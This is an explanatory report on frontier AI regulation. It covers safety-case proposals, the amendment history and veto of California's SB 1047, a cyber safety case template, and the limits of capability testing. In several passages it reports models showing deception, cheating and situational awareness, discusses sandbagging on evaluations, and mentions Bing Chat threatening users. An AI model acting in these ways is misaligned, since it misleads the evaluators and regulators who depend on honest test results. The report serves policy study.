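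Koessler and colleagues, who worked at the same research centre as most of the researchers who favoured starting with voluntary safety cases, thought regulators were the most legitimate bodies to set risk limits. They also thought limits suited early legislation, because a regulator can set them without prescribing safety measures and so avoid locking in poor ones. But they considered risk estimates too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. A hard limit also encourages companies to produce low estimates. One remedy is to divide the estimate among separate assessors, so that one judges how much AI helps an attacker obtain a pathogen and another judges how much it helps the attacker release it.

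They recommended, for the time being, using risk limits to help set capability thresholds and relying mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. A regulator could adapt this advice by estimating in advance which capabilities would push the risk past its limit, then requiring developers to show that a model lacks those capabilities or has adequate safeguards. The estimate would still be uncertain, but the regulator would make it only once, before any company had a particular model to defend. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), who included Evan Murphy, a co-author of Wasil's, took a similar view in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for "good, not perfect" thresholds with margins of safety, supplemented by qualitative judgement.

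### Broad principles first

The third paper, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), avoids numbers and recommends that lawmakers begin with broad duties, such as a requirement to reduce risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level. Regulators and outside bodies would closely monitor how developers met these duties, and governments would urgently hire people able to judge the results. More specific rules would follow as good practices emerged. A few rules could be specific from the start, such as a list of the information developers must report about their models.

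Schuett and colleagues gave safety cases a smaller role than the other two papers did. They wrote that it "might make sense" to require one before deployment, so that regulators have the information they need. They also suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, and that regulators would need wide discretion to correct bad practice.

The advice rests on seven assumptions. Schuett and colleagues say a more rule-based approach might be better if any of them is open to dispute. The right-hand column lists what would most likely change if each assumption failed.

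| Assumption | If it were wrong |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly. | Detailed rules would stay useful for longer. |
| Many safety practices are still new. | Lawmakers could write proven practices into rules. |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices. | Universities or others could do it, so developers would need less freedom. |
| Developers' incentives do not match the public interest. | Close oversight would matter less. |
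| Regulators have limited expertise and information. | Regulators could write good rules themselves. |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. | Broad duties would be hard to enforce. |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty. | Clear rules would be worth more. |

Schuett and colleagues name three conditions that would favour detailed rules: adequate safety measures exist and lawmakers can specify them, outsiders can innovate on safety about as well as developers can, and legal certainty is an important aim. They did not think these conditions held in 2024. Detailed rules can also come before general principles, as in American nuclear regulation, where the regulator's own experts wrote concrete rules at the start and the approach became more principle-based later.

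If any of the assumptions proved wrong, the argument would usually favor a stricter or more detailed law, and would never favor waiting. The case for any law rests on two earlier premises, that frontier AI poses significant risks and that companies will not reduce them enough by themselves. An opponent of any early duty has to dispute one of these premises or argue that a bad law would be worse than none.

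The assumption about judging company practices is the most open to challenge. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators lack expertise, but also that they have, or soon will have, some of the expertise needed to assess a safety case. The later outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case gives the second assumption some support, although the reviewers did not have to make a decision that a company might challenge in court. If officials cannot make such decisions, a duty to keep risk "acceptable" leaves the developer to decide what the word means.

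### Why immature tests support opposite conclusions

Both camps cite the poor state of testing, but they draw opposite conclusions, partly because they have different duties in mind. Suppose a 2024 law had required every developer to run a particular test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. If the test was poor, a dangerous model could have passed it. The developer would have obeyed the law, the public would have felt reassured, and officials would have had to amend the law to fix this. It makes sense to wait for a better test before passing such a law.

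If the law had instead required developers to show that a release kept the risk of such an attack below a stated level, the same poor test would not have been enough. The developer would have had to add trials with experts, leave a wider margin, restrict who could use the model, or delay the release. The burden of the poor test falls on the developer, who can improve it, and the public gets some protection without waiting for a better one. Bengio and colleagues wanted the methods to improve at the same time, and called on major companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

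Two disagreements remain. One is whether it is fair to hold a company to a standard that the regulator has not yet spelled out. Schuett and colleagues answered that the few companies at the frontier are rich enough to bear the uncertainty. The other is about the reviewer, because a duty to prove safety works only if somebody can reject a bad argument. If officials approve one company's test results and others copy the approach, the duty gradually becomes a duty to run that test, and the argument for waiting until tests are mature applies again.

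In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warned against demanding too much evidence before regulating. They noted that people used this demand to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. This history is a reason to ask who benefits from delay, though it does not show that any particular call for more evidence is insincere. They concluded that regulation should first help people identify and study the risks, and they listed 15 goals to that end. This conclusion supports a duty to submit safety cases at least as well as it supports a duty to prove safety.

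### Is it a ban in disguise?

If nobody can prove that an AI system is safe, a duty to prove it could stop development. Reason magazine made this complaint about a Hawaii bill that called for "affirmative proof of safety" and a state office to decide which AI products could be sold. The magazine interpreted the bill as requiring proof that a product would never harm anyone, a test that hardly any technology could pass.

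That objection does not fit the 2024 proposals well. Wasil and colleagues allowed some risk in every category. Bengio and colleagues spoke of acceptable limits, and they also replied that it is easier to show a system is safe when its capabilities are limited. They thought this made safety cases politically viable among people who disagree about the future of AI, since anyone who expects AI to remain weak should expect the duty to be easy to meet. They also wanted to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research from undue bureaucracy.

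The reply was strong in 2024, when developers could have met the duty largely by arguing that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. It weakens as models improve, and for very capable systems the duty does amount to a ban until the developer can show that the system is safe. Bengio and colleagues openly accepted this.

By 2026 developers could no longer rely as much on their models' weakness to show that they were safe. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying, at the launch of that year's *International AI Safety Report*, that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Some frontier models had since shown early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of their situation, all of which make good behaviour during a test less informative. This strengthens the case for having acted early, because a regulator created in 2026 has to begin with harder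 cases than one created in 2024, which could have started with models that were fairly easy to clear.

Other critics objected to regulating models at all. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that laws meant to make the models themselves safe could concentrate power dangerously and might be impossible to undo. Exempting small models does little to address this worry, because the few companies able to afford the strictest requirements would still control the most powerful systems. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, preferred to regulate specific applications case by case. That would suit a medical or lending product, which has an identifiable seller, but would do less about someone who uses a general chatbot to plan an attack. Koessler and colleagues thought limits on frontier developers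 were especially justified where a single event causes large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held responsible.

Liability is another way to put the burden on developers. The Institute for Law & AI agreed that AI safety remains an unsolved technical problem, but concluded that developers should bear the risk of harm because lawmakers cannot be confident that the precautions they prescribe will work. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaigning organisation, argued for strict liability, under which a victim need not prove negligence, because the relevant design, training and safety choices are hidden inside a few companies. Liability needs no reviewer, but courts can act only after the harm, and no company could fully compensate the victims of a mass-casualty attack. Bengio and colleagues wanted liability alongside safety cases.

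### Restatements since 2024

Not all supporters of a blocking power wanted to use it immediately. *Certified Safe* (2024) supported seriously considering a system in which companies need approval before release, but set out groundwork that governments should seriously pursue before applying it to frontier models. In September, scientists meeting for an international dialogue on AI safety took a firmer line. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reported that they wanted national authorities to require high-confidence safety cases before developers deploy models above specified capability thresholds. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* gave a reason similar to that of Bengio and colleagues, which is that testing gives only a coarse picture of a model.

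In 2025 some writers took the argument into international law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws on a 1995 opinion by Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, in a case that New Zealand brought over French nuclear tests. He reasoned that when damage may be irreversible, the party causing the threat should carry the burden of proof, since it may hold most of the information. The parallel with AI developers is close, but Weeramantry was dissenting, so his opinion shows that the reasoning is respectable, not that the court accepted it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty, and quotes that year's *International AI Safety Report*, which describes safety cases as a way for developers to show that they stay below "maximum risk thresholds set by the regulator", much as in the scheme of Wasil and colleagues.

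*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) addresses the hardest part of the argument most directly. It considers a single project to build highly advanced AI, whose technical teams would have to present a safety case to the project's board before passing each of a series of thresholds. It recommends that the project keep strictly to this standard, but concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for much more advanced models and that a watertight one may be impossible before training. The project might therefore have to stop for an unknown length of time.

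Government proposals have been weaker. The Institute for Security and Technology (June 2026) commented on a framework that would require CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The rule would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to finish evaluations on time, which leaves the burden of proof with the state. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that match existing industry practice had become law.

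## California's SB 1047: an attempt to legislate in 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in California's legislature on 7 February 2024, with the backing of three campaign groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The bill would initially have required AI companies to determine, before training a very large model, whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. Over the next six months legislators dropped that requirement and much else, partly to meet objections from the companies. Both houses passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

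### Training a model under the March text

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the 20 March version, the bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and any other model likely to perform about as well. A language model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, would have been covered.

Before training began, the company had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it made any of the following significantly easier to cause:

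- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own, in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

The company also had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for changes after training, since users might train the model further, connect it to other software or remove its safeguards. A capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts modified the model to bring it out, so a model would not pass merely because it refused dangerous requests.

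The 8 April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) changed few details and set out a shortcut. A company could make the determination if its model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than either a model that already had a determination or a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The shortcut would have helped companies that were catching up with the leaders. The company in the example wants to build a better model than anyone has, so it would instead have to forecast what the model could do.

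What happened next depended on the forecast.

1. If the company could make the determination, it would send its reasons to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and certify them under penalty of perjury. It could then train the model without most of the bill's other duties. If it later discovered an honest mistake, it had 30 days from the end of training to report it, and had to stop operating the model until it complied with the rest of the bill.
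2. If the company could not make the determination, it had to protect the model from theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to name the tests and results that would rule out a hazardous capability, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The company could not start training at all if an unreasonable risk of a listed harm remained.
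3. After training, it had to test the model as the protocol described. If the results now supported a positive determination, the company would send the Division its methods and results, though it could wait until 30 days after release to do so.
4. If the results did not support one, the company could still release the model with safeguards, provided that no unreasonable risk remained. A senior executive then had to certify every year that the company was complying.

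The company had to incorporate all "covered guidance" at each stage. This included documents from the Division and the standards agency NIST, the work of other standards bodies, and recognised industry best practices. A company with a better method could add it but could not simply drop the recognised ones.

The state's Attorney General would enforce these requirements in court. A judge could order a company to delete a model only after harm had occurred or if there was an imminent threat to public safety. The 8 April text did not attach that condition to fines. These could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $100 million, the maximum fine for a first violation would be $10 million.

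### How close this came to a safety case

A positive safety determination under the bill had much in common with a safety case, though the bill did not use that term. The determination concerned a particular model, set an objective and required the developer to give its reasons. The reasoning was an inability argument, meaning that the developer argued the model lacked hazardous capabilities. The objective was looser than the yearly probabilities researchers had proposed, because the bill did not say how unlikely a hazardous capability had to be before a company could "reasonably exclude" it.

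The March text's timing was stranger, because it gave legal consequences to a forecast made before training. A company that made a confident forecast escaped most of the other duties. Buhl and colleagues also wanted companies to start on a safety case before training, but only as a sketch to guide later choices. The threat of perjury was a weak check on overconfidence, because perjury normally means knowingly saying something false. An executive who sincerely believed an optimistic forecast had little to fear from it.

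Under SB 1047, a company that could not make its safety argument would have taken on further duties but could usually have gone ahead, whereas under a law that let regulators block models it would have had to wait. The bill banned training or release only where an unreasonable risk remained, and the company was the first to judge whether one did.

The protocol in step 2 was in some ways a better safety case than the determination. It had to give "reasonable assurance" either that the company would not produce a hazardous model or that its safeguards would prevent the harm, so a company could use control arguments as well as inability arguments. The yearly certificate also had to include an assessment of the risk that the protocol would prove insufficient. But a company could avoid writing either document by deciding at the outset that its model would be weak.

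Under the March text, a company did not need an official to accept its argument. The Frontier Model Division would review the yearly certificates, publish summaries and advise the Attorney General, but it could not approve or reject a model. The text therefore imposed a submission duty. It also imposed part of an adequacy duty, because an "unreasonable" determination did not release a company from its other obligations.

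The definition of "unreasonable" in the 8 April text was a sensible answer to the problem of immature tests. A determination was unreasonable if the developer ignored a risk, or a weakness in its testing, that had been identified by the time of release by another developer of a comparable model, the American AI Safety Institute, the Division, or an independent testing body that the Institute and the Division had cited. Companies did not need perfect tests under this rule, but they did need to keep up with known faults. A rival might have found a fault and kept quiet about it. The bill would have had the Division run confidential meetings where developers could compare methods, which would have helped somewhat.

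### From determination to reasonable care

The official digests of successive versions, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), show that legislators changed the determination less than a month after the March amendments. On 16 April they renamed it a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, so a company could skip it and accept the full set of duties. They also extended the penalty of perjury to the yearly certificates. A later Senate version changed the standard from reasonably excluding the possibility that a model had hazardous capabilities to having "reasonable assurance" that it did not. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, according to Bustamante's *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (2024).

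In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption. According to its analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill by then covered only models costing more than $100 million in computing power. Every developer of such a model had to write a protocol, whatever it expected the model to be capable of. The change made the bill stricter in one respect, since no company could avoid the requirement by forecasting that its model would be harmless. But it also removed the only provision that had asked a developer to establish that a model was incapable of causing a catastrophe.

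The same committee added outside review by requiring developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. This resembles the staged path Buhl and colleagues proposed, except that the law would have set the date of the second stage in advance. The committee insisted that the requirements were "not onerous", because they matched what developers already said they did, and that the bill did not create a licensing system.

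The bill changed most in August. Bustamante reports that Wiener amended it on the 15th in response to industry advice, removing the Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury. The final text, recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risks of critical harm, publish an edited protocol, and give the Attorney General the full version on request. Annual audits would start in 2026, two years earlier than planned, but the auditor would now write a report instead of issuing a certificate. The state had until 2027 to write binding rules for audits, so the first auditors might have had to start without them.

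| Version | What the developer had to do | Outside check | Enforcement before any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Decide whether it could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, and take on further duties if it could not | The Frontier Model Division receives certificates and advises the Attorney General | Fines; perjury for a false certificate |
| 16 April | The same, but the decision is optional | The same | Fines; perjury for a false certificate, including the yearly ones |
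| June | Write a protocol giving reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk, with no exemption | The Division, under a new board, and accredited auditors from 2028 | Fines; perjury for a false certificate |
| Final | Take reasonable care, and publish a protocol | Independent auditors from 2026; a board approves state guidance | Court orders; fines only for an imminent threat |

The Assembly passed the final version on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day. Bustamante gives the Senate vote as 30 to 9, while the legislative tracker LegiScan gives it as 29 to 9 (*Comments*, 2024).

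By then Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while some advocates of regulation thought the amendments had watered it down, as Kohler (2024) reports in *All Eyes on Sacramento*. Bengio called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation" and liked that it left developers to design their own protocols.

### "Wet clay": Anthropic's letter of 23 July

Many of the August changes followed a letter of 23 July from Anthropic (2024), a developer that the bill would have covered. The company wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and offered to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it listed. It agreed with the bill's premise that AI systems would probably be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future and that private companies did not have adequate incentives to manage the risk.

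Anthropic's main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement". Under the July text, the state could sue a company for large penalties because its protocol fell short, even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry with known best practices, but that best practices in AI safety were still the subject of original research.

Anthropic offered its own experience as evidence. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the company's safety framework, which was the first in the industry and less than a year old at the time of the letter. When they applied it to a product launch, they found many ambiguities. Anthropic concluded that companies needed room to experiment, and that a new state agency without firsthand experience of developing frontier models was likely to misjudge what worked.

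This is good evidence that a detailed rule written in 2023 would have contained errors. It is weaker evidence against a duty to have a sound plan, because a company can find faults in a safety process that is still useful. Anthropic also reported that it had applied the framework to two major launches and found it effective and the burden reasonable.

Anthropic's lock-in argument was narrower than later quotations suggest. Anthropic made it in support of relaxing the requirement that outsiders be able to repeat a company's tests exactly. It described safety protocols as "wet clay" and warned that overly prescriptive rules risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices for a long time. It added that training may take months, so a company cannot describe every later test in detail before training starts.

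The practical point is fair, but the lock-in point is harder to accept for this requirement. A company that publishes one test in detail does not oblige anyone to copy it, and the bill let companies revise their protocols. Lock-in would follow if officials or courts treated the first published tests as the standard. Some critics of the letter also doubted that a company could reliably carry out a test that it could not describe precisely.

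Anthropic's alternative, which it called deterrence, had three parts.

- Companies training models that cost more than $100 million would have to publish a protocol, but the state would not decide what went into it.
- Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk.
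- After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that materially contributed, even if somebody else had misused the model.

Anthropic explained the last part by comparing AI with laptops. Nobody would hold a laptop maker responsible for a terrorist attack planned on one of its laptops, because the maker cannot realistically prevent that. Developers can train AI systems to refuse to help with an attack, so Anthropic thought they had a duty to investigate such misuse and take reasonable steps against it. It expected the proposal to appeal even to people who doubted the risk, because they could choose to take no precautions, at their own peril.

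### Can liability do the work of enforcement?

Deterrence also requires someone to judge whether a safety plan was good enough. A court would do this after the disaster, knowing what went wrong but without special expertise in AI. The immaturity of the field would still be a problem, because the court would have to work out what best practice had been at the time.

Critics of the letter raised a more serious objection, that a company can lose no more than it is worth. A company worth $5 billion that causes $1 billion of damage can pay for it, so liability gives it a good reason to be careful. If it contributes to a $400 billion disaster, it can still lose only $5 billion, a little over 1% of the harm. Smaller accidents might teach the industry caution before a disaster, but nobody can count on that. The critics pointed to nuclear power, where operators can face penalties for unsafe practices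 even if nobody has been hurt. Compulsory insurance is another possible remedy, if insurers can price the risk.

Other critics thought Anthropic had the timing wrong. They argued that if very powerful AI might be only a few years away, and a government needs years to build a competent agency, it should start building one immediately. The voluntary-first path would also delay that work.

The August amendments moved the bill most of the way towards deterrence. Legislators dropped the Division and limited fines to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. When deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, courts would consider the quality of its protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers. Before any harm occurred, the Attorney General could still ask a court to order a developer to comply.

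On 21 August Anthropic (2024) sent Newsom a second letter, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version, and judged that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He noted that some companies still had no protocol and that nothing stopped the others from making misleading statements about theirs. His remaining worries included the court orders, the state's binding rules for auditors, and the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

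In July, Anthropic had cited the immaturity of the field as a reason to avoid prescriptive rules. Amodei now argued that it was also a reason to push companies to develop the science, and that a law would do this if it made courts look at the quality of a company's protocol. He conceded that transparency alone was too weak, because a company could publish very poor practices and face only public disapproval.

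Amodei wrote in the letter that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years, and that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three. If he was right about both, the danger could well have arrived before the rules. He recognized this problem and proposed adaptable regulation, such as outside auditors or a requirement that companies have a safety process, with its contents left to them. By 2026 Anthropic was circulating its own draft federal bill.

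### The veto and the demand for evidence

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not a company used it in a high-risk setting.

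Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a disaster before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". But he wanted any law to be based on empirical evidence about AI systems and where their capabilities were heading.

Others had objected more directly that the methods were immature. Kohler quotes Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, who criticised "premature requirements" based on underdeveloped science. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2024) quotes a letter in which Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, complained that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist". Sherman was right that the standards did not exist, but the bill would mostly have required developers to write their own protocols and held them to a standard of reasonableness.

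In a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had accused the bill of both going too far and not going far enough, and had not raised these criticisms while legislators could still act on them. He called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". His main point was that without the bill, American policymakers would place no binding restrictions on companies building extremely powerful technology, and that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

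The exchange left open how much evidence a legislature should need before regulating. A few months later, in the paper that warned about tobacco and fossil fuels, Casper and colleagues quoted both the veto and Lofgren's letter to Newsom as examples of demands for evidence that could delay regulation. They argued that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems. But they considered it a reason to adopt process rules, which govern how developers work, for example by requiring risk assessments, records and incident reports, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

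Companies will not necessarily document the dangers of their AI systems unprompted. After users found in early 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on how it had arisen. Casper and colleagues also cite common legal advice that employees should avoid writing down dangers, because opposing lawyers may later find the document. This was partly a problem for Anthropic's proposal, which would have made companies publish a plan. The prospect of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to keep the plan vague and the test records thin. The final bill dealt with this better by requiring companies to keep detailed test results and let an auditor see them.

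Most of the final SB 1047 consisted of process rules in this sense, but its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was substantive. A legislator who accepted Casper and colleagues' distinction could therefore have kept the protocols, records, audits and incident reports and postponed the ban. Wiener could fairly reply that the ban applied only where a developer's own assessment or a court had found an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and that it is hard to see what more evidence the state should then wait for.

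Acting early also has drawbacks. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which warns that early measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". The same passage warns that waiting could leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities jump suddenly. Bengio and colleagues had already judged that being unprepared was the worse mistake. Legislators can at least repeal an unnecessary audit requirement, though the companies and auditors that have adapted to it may resist.

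The two warnings apply differently to different parts of SB 1047. An unnecessary protocol takes up some staff time at a company with a $100 million training budget. An ineffective one is more troubling because the public may rely on it, as Newsom feared. However, the bill offered no official approval that would strengthen that trust.

### Which objections would apply to any safety case law

Several complaints were about details that a safety case law would not need, including the perjury penalty, uniform price lists for AI services and identity checks on cloud customers. A legislature could also ask for a preliminary safety case before training and a full one before release, instead of requiring developers to reach a conclusion before training. By the end of August, California's legislators had already removed the perjury penalty, the price lists and the duty to reach a conclusion before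 training.

If anything, Newsom's complaint about deployment settings supports safety cases, because a company offering a narrow service to vetted customers could cite those limits as part of its argument that the system is safe. A company could make little use of this argument for a general chatbot open to everyone, the product that most worried the bill's supporters.

His complaint about size would apply to any law with a threshold. Casper and colleagues accept that cost and computing power are poor measures of risk, but think they may be the only workable ones until public agencies can evaluate models well. A misplaced threshold that triggers paperwork does little damage, much less than one that triggers a ban.

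The risk of locking in existing methods was greatest in the March text, which required developers to follow all recognised guidance. By July, Anthropic was objecting to a duty to "consider" guidance that nobody had written yet, and that duty was a much smaller threat to new methods. A safety case law would threaten them even less if developers could still choose and defend their own methods.

The objection about open models is harder to answer. Kohler reports that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, feared the bill would "shackle open-source development" because few people would build on a model that its developer might have to shut down. The legislature partly addressed this by limiting the shutdown requirement to models that the developer controls. But anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so a developer who publishes one can hardly rely on them in a safety case.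 The developer has to argue instead that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and fewer developers will be able to do that as models improve. Any safety case law with a strict adequacy standard would therefore eventually restrict the release of the most capable open models.

Anthropic's objection to pre-harm enforcement also applies well beyond SB 1047. An adequacy duty is meant to let the state act on a bad safety argument before anyone is hurt, and that power is risky in any bill if officials cannot yet recognise a bad argument. The objection does not apply to a submission duty. Anthropic itself proposed that the law should compel companies to publish safety plans and punish false statements about them. California confirmed that a duty of that kind was politically achievable when it passed SB 53, a narrower law, in 2025.

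## A cyber safety case template: what capability tests can and cannot show

In November 2024, two months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, seven researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI published *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), an outline of the argument a developer would have to make about one danger, cyberattacks. They wanted to spell out reasoning that companies already relied on but rarely stated in full, that a company can release a model because it did badly on dangerous tasks. They chose cyberattacks because researchers understood fairly well how such attacks happen, and an inability argument because it is the simplest kind. The template therefore shows capability tests under favourable conditions, and any weakness in them here is likely to be worse for dangers that people understand less.

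### From the top claim to a test score

A developer using the template starts with the broad claim that the system poses no unacceptable risk, then divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. Each time the developer divides a claim, it must also claim that the parts cover everything that matters. Goemans and colleagues also mark "defeaters" on the diagram, which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence.

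The template does not cover the broadest claims, in which the developer would separate cyberattacks from other dangers, such as mass-casualty weapons and loss of control, and argue that the combined risk is acceptable. The developer then divides cyberattacks into those that resemble known ones and those of a new kind. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for new kinds the developer offers monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm might spread faster than the developer can react, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its own product.

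For attacks that resemble known ones, the argument has four more steps.

1. The developer lists "risk models", each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the example, a technical person without security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer must cover at least the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that a model too weak for those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
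2. The developer chooses harmless substitutes, called proxy tasks. The example uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a participant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set of exercises covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them.
3. The developer sets a threshold for each set by measuring how people with different levels of skill perform without the model.
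4. Testers run the exercises, show that the model does not lift the attacker over the threshold, and show that they tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do.

Suppose one set has 40 exercises, of which novices with only a search engine solve 4 and cybersecurity apprentices solve 15. If novices using the model solve 6, the developer can argue that the model has not raised them to an apprentice's level. If they solve 16, the inability argument fails, and the developer needs safeguards and an argument about how well those safeguards work.

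A model's score on cyber exercises means little unless it predicts success in a real attack. Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting that link with experiments and expert opinion, but volunteers in a study may be less determined than criminals. Testers may also favour exercises the model does badly on, because their employer wants to release it. Some methods of attack are secret, so a developer may need help from a national cybersecurity agency to choose the right scenarios.

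How much effort testers should make depends on the attacker they have in mind. Modest effort may be enough to represent an amateur. To represent a skilled group, testers should refine their prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, train it further on worked examples, and stop only when more work brings little improvement. A state might still do better by training the model on its private collection of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold low enough that such an improvement would not matter. They also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, but thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of it.

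### How much its writers claimed for it

Goemans and colleagues called the template a proof of concept and wrote that it "does not guarantee safety". They thought a safety case covering every risk of a frontier model was not feasible at the time. AISI added that a full case for an existing system would also have to cover the developer's organisation, such as its safety culture and the training of relevant staff.

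The diagram leaves three claims about completeness without evidence. One is true by definition, since every attack either resembles a known kind or does not. The other two could be false. A developer has to assume that only the choice of exercises and thresholds matters in judging the proxy tasks, and that weak effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons testers might underestimate a model.

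The template also avoids numerical limits on risk, because Goemans and colleagues thought that linking test scores to a probability would suggest more rigour than anyone could deliver. A regulator therefore could not use the template to decide whether a model fell below limits like those of Wasil and colleagues. Each claim in the template is either true or false, although a developer will be more confident in some than in others. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) took up this problem a few months later, using an inability argument about cyber misuse, and found it hard to express confidence as a number.

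Still, the template gives a reviewer more to examine than a bare test score, which they can only accept or doubt. With the whole argument, the reviewer can ask for the apprentices' scores, question why the developer left out a scenario, or read the transcripts to see whether the testers gave up early.

### Lower limits without upper limits

In two papers from late 2024, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined the assumptions behind such arguments. Like Bengio and colleagues, they argued that a test can set a lower limit on a model's abilities but cannot rule an ability out.

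Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws, a common type of programming error, in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When a later effort, Project Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, the model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

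Barnett and Thiergart concluded that behavioural tests cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do, however thorough they are. A model might also pick up a missing skill from material a user gives it during a conversation. Inability arguments can still work for misuse by people, because testers need only be better than attackers at bringing out the model's abilities. Testers can gain that advantage by working with versions that have had no safety training, but they lose most of it if somebody steals the model or the developer publishes it for download. Barnett and Thiergart thought testers could probably outdo amateurs but might not match a well-funded state.

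Harm by an AI system acting on its own is harder to test for, because testers cannot compare their own efforts with a human attacker's and would have to find nearly everything the system can do. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) compares the two dangers under each of the main assumptions.

| Assumption | Misuse by people | AI acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every important route to harm. | Possibly justifiable, but difficult for attackers backed by a state | Much harder, because an AI system may notice routes that people miss |
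| A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous one. | Possibly justifiable, if testers know the field as well as attackers do | No clear way to justify it, because the system may work in ways no person would |
| Testers have brought out enough of the model's ability. | Possibly justifiable, if testers have better access than attackers | No clear way to justify it |

Forecasting requires still more assumptions. Companies' safety frameworks rely on warning signs, which are weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones and give the developer time to stop. Nobody can show that the weaker abilities will come first, or that the gap will be long enough for testers to notice them. This matters most for a model that could cause harm during training or while only the company is using it, because a test just before release would come too late.

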